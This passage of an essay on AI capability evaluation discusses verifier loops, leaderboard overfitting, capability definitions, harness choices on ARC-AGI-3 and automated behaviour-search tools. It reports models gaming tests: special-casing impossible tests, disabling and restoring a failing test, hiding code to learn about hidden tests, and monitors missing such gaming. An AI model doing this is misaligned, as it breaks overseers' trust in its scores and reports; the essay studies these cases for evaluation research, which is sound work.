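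| The same option | o3, SWE-bench | 49 | 12 |

Access to the tests mattered more than the number of submissions. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and prevented models from editing the tests, but they could still special-case them.

The five-point rise from extra submissions is a limited measure of the effect of feedback, because the models could read the tests in both conditions and extra submissions also gave them more tries. With the extra submissions, the pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

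A later experiment suggests that reading the tests is often enough for a model to pass them without doing the task. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Anthropic's 5.5 models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, always by special-casing. None passed a task with conflicting tests, which a single special case can't satisfy.

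Across these runs and others with a warning in the prompt, Ghosh found 55 gamed passes. In 16 of them, the model wrote the special case before it had run any test. The other 39 came after at least one failure, but the number of failures in a row didn't predict in which runs the model would start gaming. This is a small, single-author study of short tasks, and the timing analysis was exploratory.

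Repetition matters more when the model has to discover the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Two of the models never used this exploit. The others often needed several games to discover it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

### Overfitting without intent

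Repeated scoring can inflate a result even if nobody writes a special case. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a scaffold on the same 400 questions, and every version has a true success rate of 50 percent. If their errors are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best version will score about 56 percent. The developer reports that score, but the same version would get about 50 percent on new questions.

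Combining results that scored well by luck makes the error larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses competitions in which contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. If a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 4,000 questions, about half of the sets will score above 50 percent, by an average of 0.6 points. A majority vote over those sets combines their small advantages and should score about 61 percent on the same questions, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject. Someone who adjusts a prompt after every score can inflate their results in a similar way, though by less, without noticing.

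Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it beats the last reported one by a set margin:

```
best = none
for each submission:
    score = result on the test set
    if best is none or score > best + margin:
        best = score, rounded to a multiple of the margin
    report best
```

Any other submission gets the old score back, so the contestant can't learn from small fluctuations. With a margin of one point, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. For k submissions and n test questions, the worst-case errors grow as follows:

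```
ordinary leaderboard:  at least on the order of √(k/n)
Ladder:                at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)
```

The Ladder's error depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin from the statistical noise in each comparison. When they ran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through this version, the ranking hardly changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that the competition needed it.

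Ordinary practice seems to produce much less overfitting than the worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 competitions that found little severe overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that this is because successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for quirks of the test set. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

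However, when agents had access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, their validation score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10 percent better than their score on held-out data.

The Ladder's protection also has limits. Gallego proves that one bit of feedback per round on whether the new version beats the old can be enough to inflate a score if programs can recognise individual test cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* points out that a benchmark with several rankings gives a submission more ways to set a record, and so releases more information. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits the feedback to accept or reject and spreads a fixed error allowance over all possible sequences of decisions.

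### What the remedies cost

Without a separate scorer, the lookup-table compiler would have been recorded as scoring 97 percent. But a separate scorer needs its own tests, and these must not require anything the task description leaves out. If they do, they can fail correct solutions, as many of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

The scorer's tests also have to stay secret. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and models wrote code branches specifically for it that passed the final check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, those branches disappeared.

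A scorer also loses its independence if the evaluator keeps changing the scaffold in response to the scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by repeatedly splitting the questions into one part for choosing a system and another for estimating its performance. Each split leaves fewer questions for each purpose.

Coarser feedback gives the model less to fit, but it can also remove information that a legitimate attempt needs. How much this matters depends on the task. In Verma's Python experiments, test output added almost nothing to a bare failure notice, so withholding it would have done little harm. The harm can be greater, as when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests and legitimate scores dropped.

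Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less work. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", Sonnet 5.5's gamed passes fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. Telling the model only that the session was recorded reduced them to 6. Scores on solvable tasks hardly changed, but with only 30 such tasks, the experiment could have detected only a large loss. An evaluator who adds such a sentence measures how the model behaves with it, and the model's users may not include it in their prompts.

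Reading transcripts can reveal gaming that doesn't show in the final files. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled a failing test, ran the suite and then restored the test. A model that read the full records caught all 55 gamed passes and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest ones, while fixed rules caught 27 of the gamed passes. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of the gaming. One monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it had matched a faulty test for backward compatibility. Asking the model takes little effort and may help. In all 55 of Ghosh's gamed runs, the model disclosed the special case in a requested final report, whereas Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unasked.

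### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator that finds gamed runs has to decide how to count them. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, that decision changed METR's estimate of the model's time horizon more than twentyfold (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a method that the task disallowed.

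The detected rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI test had acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon in hours | 95 percent interval | Assumption about those runs |
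|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | The model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given | The model could have solved the tasks honestly |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures is METR's standard method, but the result depends on how well METR detects cheating. A missed exploit makes the figure too high, and counting an exploit as a failure makes it too low if the model could have solved the task honestly. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect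 how often a model cheats.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

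## Whether success inside the loop counts as capability

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because nobody knows which tasks the model could have done without cheating. Even when a model doesn't cheat, its success in a loop may be partly due to the verifier, for example if the verifier rejected nine answers before the model solved the task.

In an extreme case, a program that never reads the question can get every four-option question right, even on GPQA. It picks at random among the options not yet rejected, so four attempts are enough if the verifier has a perfect answer key.

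The philosophers Harding and Sharadin use a similar example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random from its vocabulary, whatever the prompt. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a real model writes, so one success isn't enough to establish an ability.

Guessing at random until a verifier accepts an answer works well only when there are few possible answers. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten different guesses have a 1 percent chance of including the right one, and 1,000 are certain to include it. For a formal proof of 200 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, each guess has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of matching any particular proof, so guessing won't succeed in any practical number of attempts, even with a perfect proof checker.

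The guesser is therefore a useful baseline. A model's score in a loop is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the score the guesser would get with the same verifier and number of attempts.

### Whose knowledge the verifier adds

| Verifier | Knowledge it adds | What success shows | Effect on the guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | None from outside, apart from the wording of the prompts | The model can do the task if it gets the extra computation | None, because it would accept and reject at random |
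| A check that anyone doing the task could run, such as a compiler, a proof checker or worked examples in the question | The rules of a language, or facts that the task already contains | The model can do the task for anyone who attaches the same check and pays for the same attempts | Large if few answers are possible, otherwise negligible |
| A privileged verifier, such as an answer key | Facts about the answer to this particular task | The model can reach the answer with help from someone who already has it | A perfect score on any test with a short list of answers |

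A compiler may give the model information it lacks, such as which names the current version of a library accepts. The compiler still isn't privileged, because a programmer who uses the model has it too. A test suite can be an ordinary tool for a programmer who already has it, but privileged in an evaluation meant to predict how well the model will work for people without tests.

Whether success counts as capability is harder to decide when the verifier is a second model, because that model brings its own knowledge. Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier had learned from reference solutions, although it no longer needed them in use. Anyone with access to both models can run such a loop, so success is good evidence of what the pair can do, but weaker evidence about the model that writes the answers.

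Privileged verifiers also differ in how much they reveal, from only marking an answer wrong to giving hints written with access to the full solution, as in *Feedback Friction*.

### An olympiad pipeline that checks its own proofs

The best-known case of a model succeeding with no outside verifier comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model both writes the proofs and checks them. It works like this:

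1. The model writes a solution, under a prompt that puts rigour above finding the final answer.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, the same model acts as verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report, which lists critical errors (steps that break the argument) and justification gaps (steps that may be right but lack a full argument).
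4. An optional review deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the report, and the loop returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times. It rejects one if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

The models had no web search, code or other tools. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and report that it solved five of the six problems with each. They give this as 85.7 percent, but five sixths is 83.3 percent. All three models failed on the sixth problem, where Gemini's proof relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

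Requiring a proof to pass five checks can make accepted proofs much more likely to be correct if the checks are independent. Suppose that 2 percent of the proofs reaching the verifier are correct, and that one check passes 90 percent of correct proofs and 30 percent of wrong ones. After a single check, only 6 percent of the accepted proofs are correct. If a proof has to pass five times, the verifier accepts 59 percent of the correct proofs and 0.24 percent of the wrong ones, and 83 percent of the accepted proofs are correct. But a model that checks its own work tends to miss the same flaw each time. Huang and Yang's impression from long use was that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, and that running it again usually caught one it had missed, but they did not measure its error rates.

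For comparison, Huang and Yang use results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions. There, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the most promising one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent, Grok-4 21.4 and GPT-5 38.1. Huang and Yang conclude that strong models already have the mathematical ability, and that the pipeline turns these "latent capabilities" into rigorous proofs.

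The lack of an outside verifier supports counting this success as capability. The loop did not stop when an answer matched a key, so the model had to recognise a good proof as well as write one. The models of 2023 could not do this with school mathematics, where their answers got worse when they reviewed them.

The comparison with 31.6 percent is less solid because the two methods may have used different amounts of computation. An accepted solution takes at least seven calls to the model: one to draft, one to improve and five to check. Ten rounds of checking, reviewing and revising would add 30 more, so one long run could use about as many calls as the 32 solutions in the baseline. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" on each problem to get a correct solution, so the total number of calls is unknown. They also note that Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens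 per query, which is too few for a typical olympiad problem, and that the first draft nearly always used them all. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from letting the model reason for longer.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing either. If each of six problems counts as solved or unsolved, a single run can score 33 percent but not 31.6, so the baseline must include partial credit, an average over several runs, or both. The pipeline's figure counts complete solutions from runs that succeeded. Choosing those runs requires no outside knowledge if each run ends when the pipeline accepts its own proof. But if a person discards accepted proofs that turn out to be wrong and starts again, that person is a privileged verifier.

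Hints raise the same concern. In the first experiments, Gemini received a hint to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without the hints, using more computation. Huang and Yang take this to confirm that the hints only made the search more efficient. That seems right, but the result also shows that outside knowledge and computation can substitute for each other. A hint that rules out half of the approaches a model might try helps about as much as doubling the number of attempts.

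An independent test removes some of these doubts. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university-level competition held after the code's release, so Huang and Yang could not have chosen the runs. The pipeline scored 94.5 percent, which would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, and the model alone scored 57.7 percent. The pipeline still used more computation than the model alone, so it's unclear how much of the 37-point gap came from the bug reports.

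"Latent" is a reasonable word for this if it comes with a limit on the number of runs. Without a limit, every proof would count as latent in UNIFORM, because some run would produce it. Gemini differs from UNIFORM because it found the proofs in a practical number of runs and, as far as the evidence goes, picked them out itself.

### Failures that an evaluator may repair

When a model fails a task, the evaluator has to decide whether to fix the problem and count the result or let the failure stand. METR's guidelines give different rules for spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs.

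A spurious failure, such as a refusal, a crash, a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, or an ambiguous task that the model interpreted reasonably, has an easy fix that works on almost any set of tasks. The evaluator should repair these failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task, patching the run or counting it as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to reduce real failures on a separate development set, but must not repair any that remain in the final test. A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix for one kind of task that may hurt performance on others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, which a verifier loop could easily cause. The evaluator may repair a tradeoff in the final test, or work on it beforehand and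 then leave it unrepaired.

These rules can classify feedback messages as well as failures. In the interval example, the task never specified whether touching intervals should merge, so a message that clarifies this fixes a spurious failure. The model made the error with nested intervals itself, so a message pointing it out would help with something closer to a real failure.

METR draws a similar line for missing knowledge. Missing facts are a spurious problem if one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply them, but the failure is real if each task needs its own hint. This rule handles the guesser correctly. An evaluator might call the loop ordinary scaffolding because its code is the same for every question, but the answer key holds a different fact for each question, and no single text could replace it.

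METR wrote the guidelines to prevent underestimates, so they are less suited to showing that a model *can* do something. For example, METR warns evaluators not to lower the score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. It gives no matching warning about raising the score, though it does tell evaluators to look out for overfitting, memorised solutions and lucky guesses. This emphasis makes sense for a safety test, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one. A developer advertising a model's skill has an incentive to overstate it, and the same freedom to rerun failures would inflate the score.

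### What a particular user could do

Another approach is to consider who will use the model. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious actors. In its protocol, actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much computation they can afford, and whether they have the expertise to write good prompts and assess the outputs.

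A user who can judge a model's outputs can act as the verifier. A test that uses an answer key to pick the best of ten synthesis plans may therefore accurately estimate what an experienced chemist could achieve with the model, but it overestimates what a novice who can't tell the plans apart could achieve. In hacking, any attacker can often check whether an exploit works by trying it on the target.

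Under this approach, the verdict on the guesser depends on whether the verifier is available in real use and how many attempts it allows, even though the guesser is equally ignorant in every case. Pairing it with the answer key to a science exam helps nobody, since anyone who has the key already has the answers. But if it can try codes without limit on a four-digit lock, it will open the lock after about 5,000 attempts on average, which gives the owner good reason to worry. If the lock shuts down after three wrong codes, the guesser's chance of success is 0.03 percent.

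Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should also consider who will use the model. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include adjusting computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts. The code's safety section covers models rather than complete AI systems, but according to one of its recitals, in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, risk assessment should also cover the software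 around a model and the computing resources available when it runs.

If evaluators aimed only to minimise under-elicitation, they would favour the loop with the highest score. The requirement to match real actors limits this, because it rules out using an answer key that no misuser has. The institute's summary of developers' practice mentions pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a score describes an actor who can recognise a good answer among five or has the means to try all five.

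#### Low and high estimates

A forecaster might use two scores for the same model, a low estimate from a plain prompt and a high one from the best elicitation available. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments may indicate where capabilities are heading, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR asks evaluators to add a safety margin for gains from further elicitation, larger models and time. It also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests testing this by having another team try.

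A loop in which the model checks its own work can give a sensible high estimate of its capability, because users can already buy the extra computation and developers may later train models to do the same checking within a single answer. A loop with a compiler can also give such an estimate for users who have a compiler.

A score obtained with an answer key is a riskier guide, though it may still have some value. Developers can use answer keys in training to make a model's occasional right answers more frequent, so a high pass@k might predict how often the next model succeeds on a single attempt. This inference fails for the guesser, because its correct answers have no connection with the questions. Rewarding them would not help it answer new ones.

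### A common harness or each model's best

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 started a dispute about how much of the surrounding software to hold constant. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goals. The score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model scored when ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, ran it in two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Neither harness adds a verifier. The table gives percentage scores for some of the reasoning settings, which control how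 much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and expects a future general intelligence to manage with it. It treats performance with a provider's own features as a separate question, and will publish both results, clearly labeled.

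OpenAI had argued the other side in July, before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because its own products use them. It has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its argument about real use is sound, because customers who run Sol in those products get the version that keeps its reasoning between actions.

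Mixing the two kinds of result is harder to defend. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes a widely repeated comparison, which Constantin's own outlet had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. But the title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games, so the harness can't explain Astra's score without a much better model.

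A player that acts at random would gain almost nothing from either harness, because it would ignore anything it remembered and neither harness contains the solutions. The games show the player when it reaches a new level, and random moves might eventually complete an easy one, but the score penalises every extra action, so this would earn little. The 37-point difference between Astra's best scores is therefore evidence about the conditions in which the model can use its own abilities, unlike a difference that comes from an answer key.

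### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin offer a definition of capability that bears on all of these positions. They first distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he still has that ability even if he gets some wrong in bad light. Conversely, if every forgery in a test is in worse condition than the real vases, someone who sorts by condition will get a perfect score without being able to detect forgeries.

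To handle both cases, Harding and Sharadin define a capability through what happens when a model "tries", which they mean in a thin sense that requires no will or intention. Slightly simplified, the definition and their behavioural test for trying are:

```
M can do X if there are background conditions B under which,
reliably across X-tasks:
    if M's output is best explained as directed at X, M succeeds

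test for "directed at X":
    the output changes when X-relevant parts of the input change
    the output stays the same when only irrelevant parts change
```

Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and other scaffolding. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model replies 57. If the model was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the symbol. If the prompt had told it to answer 57 to everything, its reply to 23 + 34 would be just as correct, but it would still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

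The guesser's individual answers also don't count as attempts, because they don't depend on the question. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, an evaluator discards outputs that aren't attempts, and so would have none of the guesser's answers left to assess. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim that depends on a narrow range of attempts, which also prevents the definition from crediting a model that never tries.

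If the evaluator applies the same test to the final output of the loop, the guesser passes, because the accepted answer changes with the answer key when the question changes and stays the same when the question is only reworded. Whether this counts as capability depends on whether the key is part of the system being tested. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token, and treat everything else as background. But they consider this choice largely a matter of convention and accept that very complex scaffolding may amount to a new model.

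Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires only that *some* background conditions lead to reliable success, so an evaluator could count an answer key among those conditions. They foresee one such trick, a prompt that contains the answer, and rule it out because the model would then be repeating the answer rather than solving the problem. That reply doesn't cover a key that only accepts or rejects answers. If a model makes a genuine attempt each time and is right on one attempt in ten, every attempt passes the test for trying, and with enough attempts the loop almost always ends in success. To avoid calling this a reliable ability, the evaluator has to measure reliability before the key selects an answer.

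Harding and Sharadin's argument about content filters supports that repair. They imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability while the combination of model and filter lacks it. An answer key is also a filter, because it blocks wrong outputs. If their conclusion is right, then by the same reasoning a perfect answer key doesn't give the model an ability it lacked.

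Their account supports OpenAI's approach to comparing models over ARC Prize's. They argue that identical conditions can hold back one model more than another, so a fair comparison should give each model the conditions in which it does best. But somebody has to find those conditions for every model, and a developer will search harder for its own. A common harness avoids that bias but may measure how well each model suits the harness. ARC Prize's decision to report results from both kinds of harness is reasonable, since neither solves the problem alone.

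Claims about what a model can do are different from claims about what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with help from a model that can't create it on its own. Much of the disagreement about elicitation is between people making these different claims. METR's rule against task-specific hints concerns the model, while the AI Security Institute's protocol also considers the person using the model.

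### Naming the verifier and the budget

The claim "the guesser can answer graduate-level science questions" is true if the guesser has an answer key to check its guesses and four attempts at each question, and false if it has neither. A claim that leaves out the verifier and the number of attempts can therefore be true or false of the same system. Including both keeps the claim from misleading anyone. Someone who reads "with a perfect answer key and four attempts, the guesser answers every four-option question correctly" can easily see that the knowledge came from the key.

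The claim "Gemini 2.5 Pro can solve five of the six olympiad problems" can lead readers to imagine a single query. "Gemini 2.5 Pro solves five of the six when it checks its own proofs" is better, and a complete claim would also give the number of runs and model calls. Even when the model is its own verifier, readers need those numbers to tell whether they could get the same result.

One could object that tying every capability claim to a particular verifier and budget abandons the idea of capability altogether and leaves only a list of test results. People want to know what a model can do so that they can predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has tested. Competence, as Harding and Sharadin describe it, stays the same across different ways of eliciting it. Such a list is least useful where the stakes are highest, since an attacker will choose a verifier that the evaluator didn't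 think of.

The objection is right that a list of scores isn't enough, but a general claim still has to rest on such results. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level of reasoning effort, so a claim about that harness doesn't need to mention effort. A claim about the Standard harness does, because scores there ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. Evaluators can't know which conditions make no difference unless they record them. Specifying conditions is also routine for examiners, who state whether students may bring a calculator or a textbook and how long they have.

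The objection remains stronger against claims that a model *cannot* do something. A model that failed with a compiler and 50 attempts might succeed with 5,000 attempts or with an expert reading the drafts. Stating the verifier and the budget clarifies the limits of the claim but doesn't extend them. An evaluator who wants to reassure the public has to judge which verifiers a determined attacker could obtain, which depends on knowledge of attackers as much as on tests of the model.

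## Loops that search for a behaviour

A verifier loop can also search for a behaviour in a model, such as flattering or deceiving users. A second model, the searcher, writes test conversations and holds them with the model under test, the target. The verifier is a judge, usually another model, that reads each conversation and decides whether the target showed the behaviour. The searcher uses each verdict to write the next conversation. The feedback improves only the tests, because the target retains nothing from earlier conversations.

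### One cycle of a search

Suppose the evaluator is looking for flattery, defined as praise that the quality of the work doesn't support. One search might go like this:

1. The searcher reads the definition and invents a situation in which a user shares a weak short story and asks for an opinion.
2. The searcher plays the user. The target replies that the story has promise but the plot doesn't hold together.
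3. The judge compares the conversation with the definition and gives it 2 out of 10, noting that the target criticised the plot openly.
4. The searcher reads the score and the note and changes the situation. The user now mentions six years of work on the story and a plan to send it to publishers tomorrow.
5. The target replies that the story is ready to send. The judge gives this conversation 8 out of 10, which is above the evaluator's threshold of 7, so the loop records a hit and stops.

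The judge's note in step 3 is the diagnostic here, because it showed the searcher that a plain request for an opinion wasn't enough.

### Petri and Bloom

The published tools differ in how the verdict gets back to the searcher. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), it goes through a researcher, who starts by writing a short instruction describing a situation to test. The searcher, called the auditor, plays the user and simulates any files or software that the target tries to use. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge then scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions, and the researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the instructions.

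Anthropic tested 14 target models with 111 instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 showed more deception of users. Anthropic warns that the scores are seldom useful as absolute numbers, because many of the instructions aren't designed to bring out the behaviour that a given dimension measures. Comparisons between models are more informative.

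When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and to underrate worrying transcripts. Averaging over five judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but not the effect of errors they all share. Petri is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and the AI Security Institute, according to documentation quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*.

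*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring one chosen behaviour. A model works out what the behaviour involves, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and plays each one with the target. A conversation ends when this model decides that the target has shown the behaviour, or at a turn limit, so the model is both searcher and verifier. A judge then acts as the scorer, rating every transcript from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The judge's scores don't influence later scenarios.

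Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten planted quirks. For each one, they gave a Claude model a hidden instruction to show the quirk and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom found a clear difference for nine quirks, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, the highest of the judges they tried, probably in part because they had refined the judge's prompt using mistakes made by Claude models.

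The elicitation rate depends on the searcher as well as the target. One planted quirk made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 was the searcher, compared with about 6 points for the other searchers. How much the searcher reasons can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues varied this in a test of whether models favour themselves. Sonnet 4.5 always ranked as the least biased, but the order of the other three Claude models shifted considerably.

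### Training the searcher

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains searchers called investigators. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a model that receives a desired response, or a description of one, and learns to write prompts that produce it. Because the investigator starts as an ordinary language model, its prompts tend to be fluent text instead of the gibberish that some automatic methods find. According to the lab's description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce later trained investigators by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The verifier's verdict then changes the investigator itself as well as its next prompt.

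Rare behaviours make this training difficult, because an investigator that never gets a hit never gets a reward. A talk in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a remedy called the propensity bound, which samples replies from a separate "proposal" model and gives a smoother reward. The standard way to build a bound of this kind, for a judge that scores each reply between 0 and 1, is:

```
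log(target's average score on the prompt)
    ≥ average, over replies y from the proposal model, of
      log(score of y) + log P_target(y) − log P_proposal(y)
```

Suppose only two possible replies show the behaviour, and the target would write one with probability 0.0006 and the other with probability 0.0004. The behaviour's true rate on this prompt is 1 in 1,000, so 100 sampled replies would usually contain neither. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the bound gives 0.00098, close to the true rate, and the target doesn't have to produce either reply. The investigator can then tell whether a new prompt has raised the rate from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The calculation needs the target's probabilities, which are readily available for models with published weights.

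Transluce's newest result, *WeirdChat* (2026), is a public catalogue of over 1,300 behavioural patterns that automated methods brought out in such models. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

### A hit rate is not a frequency

How often users meet a behaviour depends on two things:

```
frequency in use = sum over all possible conversations of
    (conversation's share of ordinary use)
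    × (chance that the target shows the behaviour in it)
```

A search looks for conversations in which the behaviour is likely, however common or rare those conversations are. It therefore tests whether the behaviour can be found, rather than how often it happens in ordinary use.

The answers can differ greatly even if the searcher learns nothing from one conversation to the next. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, a search of 1,000 independent conversations finds it with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 5,000 conversations per search, the probability is 99 percent. An evaluator could truthfully report either hit rate for the same rare behaviour, depending on the number of conversations per search.

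An adaptive search finds the behaviour sooner. Suppose the behaviour occurs only when the stakes are high for the user. High-stakes conversations make up 1 percent of use, and the target shows the behaviour in a tenth of them, so the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. A searcher that discovers this pattern after 20 conversations, and writes only high-stakes conversations from then on, has a 96 percent chance of finding the behaviour by the 50th conversation. With 50 ordinary conversations, the chance would be only 5 percent. If users later had high-stakes conversations a tenth as often, the overall rate would drop to 1 in 10,000, but the search would succeed just as often.

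### When most flags are wrong

A judge's false alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of other conversations. If the behaviour occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, then 100,000 conversations contain 100 cases, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 conversations without the behaviour, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8 percent, are correct. The formula is the same as for accepted outputs, with flags in place of acceptances. A search that stopped at the first flag would usually end with a false alarm, and an evaluator who counted flags would overestimate the behaviour's frequency about elevenfold.

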